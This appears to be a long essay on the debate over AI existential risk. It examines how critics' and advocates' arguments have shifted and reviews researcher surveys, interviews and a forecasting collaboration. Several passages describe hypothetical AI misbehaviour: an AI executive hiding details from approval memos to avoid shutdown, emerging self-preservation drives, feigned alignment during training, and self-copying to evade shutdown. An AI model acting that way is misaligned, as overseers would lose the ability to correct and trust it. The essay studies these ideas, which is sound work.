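Critics as a group can seem to change arguments even if no individual critic does. In a hypothetical group of ten critics in 2015, six say that dangerous AI is too far away, and four say that machines would not want power. AI then improves quickly, and five of the six are persuaded and start to warn about the danger themselves, so they no longer count as critics. Four of the remaining five say that machines would not want power. The share of critics who rely on distance has fallen from 60 per cent to 20 because five people reasonably changed their minds, while the other five kept their original arguments. An observer who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that critics had replaced a failed argument with a new one.

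Hinton's departure also put former opponents on the same side. VentureBeat notes that as late as 2022 he and LeCun had both argued against Marcus and others who said deep learning had hit a wall. A year later Hinton was warning about extinction, and LeCun and Marcus were both arguing against him, despite their earlier disagreement about what AI could do.

Grouping critics together can also be misleading. In the autumn of 2026, four well-known critics rejected the warnings within about a month of one another, but they had little else in common.

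- Marcus expected superintelligence eventually and thought the warnings had enriched the companies.
- LeCun thought AI too limited to take over, and opposed slowing it down.
- Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objected to the vocabulary.
- The computer scientist Cal Newport thought superintelligence was a fairy tale and wanted someone to restrain the companies anyway.

Jordan had complained about the term "artificial intelligence" since 2019. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction word. He didn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thought it very harmful as the main way of talking about the technology. LeCun also used the phrase "science fiction" that month, but he meant that today's AI isn't smart enough to take over. A demonstration of much smarter AI would count against LeCun's argument but wouldn't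 affect Jordan's complaint about the word.

Newport now advocates intervention, as many safety advocates do, but he doesn't accept the risk argument. He blames the year's incidents on reckless experiments by companies that want to build superintelligence. He favors intervention because he thinks these companies are pursuing something that doesn't exist and that their beliefs make them incapable of reform.

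No one person retreated from "it will never happen" to "it won't be so bad", though quoting Ng on Mars, then LeCun on leaky sandboxes, then Marcus on the difficulty of killing everyone could give that impression. To show that somebody keeps changing the argument, we need two statements by the same person and a reason to think the later one replaced the earlier.

### How safety advocates have moved

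Advocates' forecasts have changed at least as much. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the century, but none did. In 2014 some advocates expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did, whereas many now expect it sooner. In September 2026, according to Newport, the Anthropic engineer Samuel Marks said that AI could cause human extinction in "the next few years".

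Advocates have also changed their minds about how quickly the decisive change would happen. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, and then, for a little more money, of the baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design something larger and cheaper. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed at length the possibility that one project would get far ahead of all the others.

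Many safety researchers later came to doubt that any project could leap so far so suddenly. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be very fast but continuous, so weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest arrived. By 2026 the intelligence explosion was central again to forecasts like the one by Lifland and his colleagues. They describe it as a company's AI workforce speeding up the company's research, rather than a single machine redesigning itself.

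Descriptions of the threat have changed more than once, beginning with Wiener's. Before 1960, in a remark Pinker quotes, Wiener said the machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it". In 1960 he warned that learning machines could escape effective control. In a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he still thought machines might get the upper hand, but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", because people no longer bothered to ask what they should leave to a machine.

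Later writers added to the list. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, credits Good with identifying a further threat, rapid self-improvement that ends in loss of control. It sorts the risks into six types, one of which does not require any single institution to be mainly responsible for the harmful technology, unlike the scenario of one misaligned machine in one laboratory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in May that Yoshua Bengio was warning about a more familiar risk, machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

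Critics could fairly ask whether advocates have also kept their conclusion but changed their reasons. The same three-step calculation applies to them. Suppose that in 2015 an advocate put the probability of a sufficiently capable system at 0.5, of its having badly wrong goals at 0.8, and of its defeating human control at 0.5, for a total risk of 20 per cent. Language models then turn out to understand people's wishes much better than the advocate expected, so the figure for badly wrong goals falls to 0.4 and the total should fall to 10 per cent. An advocate who still says 20 per cent needs to point to something else that has become more likely.

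Rapid progress is an obvious possible explanation for why the advocate's estimate has hardly moved. If it has also raised the chance of a capable system from 0.5 to 0.9, the total comes to 18 per cent, and the estimate follows from the evidence. An unchanged estimate is therefore suspicious only until the advocate explains it.

Some advocates can also say that they never relied on machines misunderstanding people. Several of them wrote before language models existed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers wanted but might not care. They therefore have less to revise than someone whose main example was a machine that takes a wish too literally. But they should still revise their views slightly, because making chatbots friendly was easier than expected.

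The shift from expecting sudden change to expecting gradual change should also lower the estimated probability of a machine defeating human control, because gradual improvement gives people more warnings and more chances to correct mistakes. In 2019 Christiano gave a reason why the probability might not fall by much. He described a world that hands more and more decisions to AI systems which pursue easily measured targets, until people can no longer change direction. Critics can dispute that reason, but an advocate who gave up the sudden takeover and kept the same estimate without giving a reason would be in Samuel's position in 1981.

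Even careful advocates don't always explain how they reached their estimates. Carlsmith gave a probability for each premise in 2021, but when he raised his estimate in 2022 he gave only a new total, so readers can't tell from the revision which premise he had come to find more likely.

Both cautions about critics also apply to people who warn about AI risk. Those who stop worrying about extinction are no longer counted as advocates, so the remaining group may look more alarmed every year even if none of its members has changed their views. Wiener, Good, Bengio and Marks are also different people, and their fears don't form a single shifting argument, just as the views of LeCun, Jordan and Marcus don't.

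## Whether critics engage with the safety arguments

How a critic's position has changed doesn't show whether the critic ever understood the risk argument. Samuel kept his conclusion for 21 years and Schmidt reversed his, and either could have done so without studying what the other side wrote. Advocates often complain that critics haven't engaged with the arguments, but the complaint is fair only if a critic can count as having engaged and still disagree. Four questions can test whether a critic has engaged.

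1. Does the critic describe the argument in a form its advocates would accept?
2. Does the critic say which step fails?
3. Does the critic give a reason?
4. Does the critic answer the reply that advocates are known to make?

Answering advocates' known reply is the hardest part, because a critic can state the argument fairly after reading one good article but has to follow the debate to know what advocates say next. On his former blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a 2008 scale by the programmer Paul Graham that ranks responses from name-calling up to refuting an opponent's central point. Alexander objects that people sometimes refute points that nobody should have made. It is just as unhelpful to refute a claim that no serious advocate makes, such as that a machine will wake up and resent its makers. The test therefore starts with how the critic describes the argument.

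A critic who would rather spend money on malaria than on AI safety can accept every step of the safety argument. For such a critic, the second question is which comparison of sizes or costs advocates have got wrong. The table applies the test to the arguments discussed so far.

| Argument | How it does on the test |
|---|---|
| The danger is too far away | Ng names a step and gives a technical reason, but neither he nor Etzioni estimates how long preparation would take |
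| Only future generations are affected | It usually fails the first question, because many advocates fear for people now alive |
| It distracts from present harms | Richards and colleagues give a clear reason, the scarcity of attention, but ranking the dangers also requires an estimate of the risk |
| Machines are limited and would not seek power | Müller and Cannon set out the premises and say exactly what is wrong with them; Pinker names a step but only partly answers instrumental convergence |
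| People would notice and stop it | Narayanan and Kapoor give detailed reasons and say when these would no longer hold |
| There is no evidence | Barnett and colleagues take on a particular book and answer its authors' replies, but other advocates hold a broader version of the argument |
| The warnings serve their authors | It names no step, even where the accusation is true |

Engaging with the safety arguments doesn't make a critic right, and someone who has read nothing about AI but is sure it can't kill everybody may turn out to be correct.

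### What AI researchers know about the arguments

Most AI researchers never publish their objections, so *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed them directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

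The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The last three columns of the table give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

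| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
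| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 42 per cent thought AGI too far away to worry about and 77 per cent wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with AI that falls well short of AGI. But the overlap means that not all of the 77 per cent accepted the risk argument.

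The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems as they become more capable than people). Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

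In the survey, 21 per cent of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. The paper's table of familiarity shows that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, while the other 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

Even the correct figures measure only familiarity with a term, and people can know an argument without knowing what its advocates call it. Samuel discussed a machine's "subsidiary intentions" in 1960, decades before anyone used the term "instrumental convergence". In Field's survey, 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI. Since 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, at least 14 per cent of respondents accepted something close to the idea without knowing much about the term. A critic can also understand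 the risk argument without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition, another of the four safety terms, which refers to a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

Familiarity and worry could be linked because reading about safety makes people worry, or because worried people read more about safety. A few specialists could also produce the link. Suppose all 10 safety researchers in a sample know a concept and none thinks people can always turn AI off. Among the 100 other researchers, 15 know the concept, and the share who think people can always turn AI off is 40 per cent whether or not they know the concept. Then 24 per cent of all those who know the concept agree with the statement, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't, even though learning the concept has changed nobody's mind. Field's sample did include about 10 safety researchers,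 mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

A critic could also use Field's reasoning to argue that the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less than others about machine learning, might be worried because they are unfamiliar with engineering.

Field's reading experiment was a better test of cause because it assigned texts at random. Some people read Stuart Russell on alignment, some read an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and others read part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. A comparison group read a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each text, so only a large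 effect would have been clear. The experiment gives no support to the idea that a short introduction is enough to persuade experts, though it doesn't show that arguments can't persuade them.

### What researchers said when they heard the argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, giving them more than a short passage. Of the 97, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The website *Interviews* has anonymised transcripts from the 83 who agreed to share them.

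Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive instructed to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. He asked whether they accepted that such a system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. He then supposed that the system noticed its plans were failing because people kept shutting it down, and so began leaving things out of the memos it sent them for approval.

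Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 that it was not, so at least 18 said both in a single conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about shutdown, 55 called it valid at some point. Only 41 per cent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, but those who had were not much more likely than the others to call the first argument valid, and 30 of the 55 who called it valid had never heard of the field. This suggests that unfamiliarity does not explain most of the disagreement.

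Many of those who rejected the first argument thought that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch the problem, that nobody would write such a badly chosen objective, or that alignment didn't have to be perfect. The most common objections to the argument about shutdown were that designers would avoid giving a system an incentive to avoid being shut down and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. Published critics make much the same points. Once Gates had explained the argument, these researchers could say which step they doubted and why, though advocates have replies to all these objections.

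When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These answers were self-reported, and Gates did not ask everyone every question. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic second check. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so researchers might respond differently now.

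### Who reads to the end

Advocates sometimes point out that people who have studied the whole argument mostly accept it. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* that this may be poor evidence, because people who find the first round of arguments unconvincing usually stop reading, and so it is mostly those it persuaded who go on to the second.

Suppose that 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and at each step a fifth of those remaining reject that step and leave. About 328 people will reach the end. If an advocate then asks only the people who studied the whole argument, all of them will agree with it, even though it failed to convince about two-thirds of those who started.

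The advocate will also have a good answer to each of the 672 people who left, because each of them rejected a claim that 80 per cent of the people who considered it accepted. To the believers, the sceptics seem to have made a variety of odd mistakes. This would happen whether the argument was sound or worthless. The same process would also produce a pattern like the one Field found, because people who reject the first step seldom go on to learn the technical terms.

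A reader replied that they had changed their mind over about four years because critics who had read the arguments didn't seem to understand or address the main points. The quality of critics' answers is better evidence than a count of who agrees, since one can check whether an answer addresses the point. But this reader's assessment still depends on which critics they read, and it comes from someone who has come to accept the argument.

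Another reader noted that if people reject steps more or less at random, as the model assumes, one more good objection should persuade a large share of the remaining believers to drop out. Committed believers rarely change their minds so easily, so the reader concluded that people who hold a mistaken minority view probably share some bias. If so, the people who finish the argument are even less representative than they would be under the model. Critics may go through a similar process, since someone satisfied by the first rebuttal of the risk argument has little reason to read the reply to it.

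One way to avoid the problem would be to choose people before anyone knows whether they will be persuaded, and have them study the whole case. Trammell thinks that most randomly chosen people would remain unpersuaded even if they were forced to hear every argument for an uncommon belief of this kind.

### Forecasters who studied each other's case

The closest anyone has come to that experiment is a 2023 project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the other two and all of the concerned group were experts in the field. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant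 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
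| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned and sceptical groups barely changed their views, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for the small changes that did occur. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so this wasn't simply a failure to listen. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission is serious because someone who starts from that point will ask how people would survive, while a sceptic will ask how AI could possibly kill them all.

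Both groups thought very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how long it would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

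The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between them. Participants would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that they relied partly on people they trusted.

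One commenter took the result as a strong sign that the risk argument isn't good enough, because it had failed to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records. The sceptics had less to lose by changing their minds than people who had devoted their careers to AI safety. But they had earned their reputations mainly by forecasting geopolitics, and superforecasters did badly in Todd's comparison of forecasts about AI.

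The institute also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which may have left out the people most likely to change their minds. The concerned participants were recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Trammell's random readers would have included more undecided people. Still, the project shows that somebody can spend 80 hours on the risk argument, explain it well and still put the danger at about 1 in 800, so advocates can't assume that a person who gives a low number hasn't studied the argument.

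### Lists that begin with the verdict

Some advocates have tried to answer critics by cataloguing the objections they raise. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects about 35, from "Too Far" to "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and sorts them into six groups. Most published critics address far fewer of the arguments against them. The list shows what sceptics say, but Yampolskiy explains why people are sceptical before considering whether they are right.

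His reasons are that some sceptics aren't experts, some are experts in the wrong subject, and others are professional sceptics, haven't read the literature, attack weak versions of the argument or have money at stake. Each reason applies to some sceptics. But if psychologists don't count because they aren't experts, and AI researchers don't count because their expertise isn't in safety, the only experts left are safety researchers, many of whom chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious.

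Yampolskiy also compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". There is no such consensus on how large the risk is. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while the concerned forecasters ended at 20 per cent. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, so he describes people who doubt only the evidence about superintelligence as sceptics, not deniers.

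He thinks the strongest answer to sceptics is that somebody could deliberately build a malevolent AI. But that is misuse, so it doesn't answer a critic who says AI won't develop harmful goals by accident.

In their survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". One section, for example, is called "Crux of Time Illusion". This scheme has no place for a sound objection, so a reader can't use it to tell which objections are strongest. It also makes it easy to treat a labeled objection as answered.

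- The sceptic Michael Shermer argues that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. They reply that AI is already harmful, which doesn't make the chain any more likely. They could have replied that the links aren't independent and that there is more than one chain.
- The computer scientist Michael Littman compared early safety work to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". They reply that the safety community has published a significant amount of research, but Littman's doubt was whether such research would be useful.
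- They cite Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, among people who think there is plenty of time to prepare, and note that he gives a 90 per cent chance of things going well by default. That leaves a 10 per cent chance that they won't, which many people would consider a good reason to work on safety.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give better replies elsewhere, for instance that safety measures may take longer to develop than AGI. They also distinguish people who deny any danger from more careful sceptics who want further research. But they promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", and people seldom read a critic charitably while looking for a motive. Critics can be uncharitable too. Andreessen compared sincere advocates to a cult, and Yampolskiy reports that critics have called safety researchers names such as "alchemists" and "AI weenies".

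### Two critics who pass

Katja Grace's list of counterarguments is more useful because she leaves open whether each objection succeeds. She first sets out the case for concern in three steps: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and the AI will be able to take control. Advocates would recognise this as their argument. Grace then looks for gaps in each step.

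One of these gaps concerns how close a machine's values must be to ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single component of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future almost worthless. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but image generators that learn from many examples don't leave out noses. They make small errors, and she says it isn't obvious that small errors in values would be disastrous. She acknowledges the known objection that a system might only pretend to share our values during training, and that its real values could be very different.

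Another gap is the assumption that a machine slightly more intelligent than a person would be far more powerful. Most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations, which is why an average person today can order drinks from across the world, while a genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, and that the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. But she also thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so this gap may make little difference.

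Grace's most provocative objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. Companies also pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet hardly anybody expects them to exterminate us. An obvious reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse to carry out a terrible plan. Grace anticipates this and says that advocates should then include this difference in their argument. That is fair, and they can do so by adding that AI workers might not refuse.

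She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She also says she hasn't reviewed the literature and that someone may already have filled some of the gaps. So she does very well on the first three questions and makes only a limited claim on the fourth.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, closely examines one step in the argument, instrumental convergence. He works from Carlsmith's own premises, so he avoids attacking a version of the argument that nobody holds. He also makes clear that answering his objection would take evidence that AI would go as far as disempowering humanity, not just another example of power being useful. He deals less well with a known reply, MIRI's earlier explanation of why a chatbot's good answers about ethics are weak evidence of its values.

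### Whether advocates answer the best critics

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) defended the risk argument against Grace's objections point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, published the same year as her critique. They argue that existing work already addresses each objection, or that the objection no longer applies if the risk argument is put slightly differently. They take her case seriously and don't speculate about why she holds it.

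Changing the argument is legitimate if the new version is better, but it can leave critics unsure which version to answer. A reader of Trammell's essay made this complaint when looking for a standard argument for halting AI research. The reader wanted the premises numbered, so that critics could name the one they rejected and both sides could discuss why. Carlsmith had already numbered the premises of the risk argument in 2021, which is probably one reason Thorstad's criticism of his version is so precise.

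An advocate can't always answer Grace's objections by supposing a more capable machine. She suggests that a moderately superhuman system might do better by working within society than by trying to overpower it. An advocate can reply that this would no longer hold for a sufficiently capable system. But the capability required could rise if people get better at overseeing AI or have other AI systems to help them. The advocate therefore needs to argue that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's means of controlling it.

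Other advocates have responded to arguments that are easier to rebut. Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* responds to arguments he has heard in conversation for a "no worry" conclusion. Those arguments deserve an answer, since Gates heard similar ones from researchers who build AI. But Grace and many of the sceptical forecasters don't draw that conclusion. The forecasters often found their own estimates worryingly high, even though the other group's were about 170 times higher.

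An answer to critics like these has to address questions of degree, such as how far a system's goals would be from ours, how strongly it would seek power, and how quickly people could respond. Alexander's long reply to Pinker and the forum debate about Barnett and colleagues' essay touched on some of these. Jenner and Treutlein argue that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't discuss in detail two questions that much of the disagreement with Grace depends on: how hard the remaining problems are, and how likely other people are to solve them anyway.
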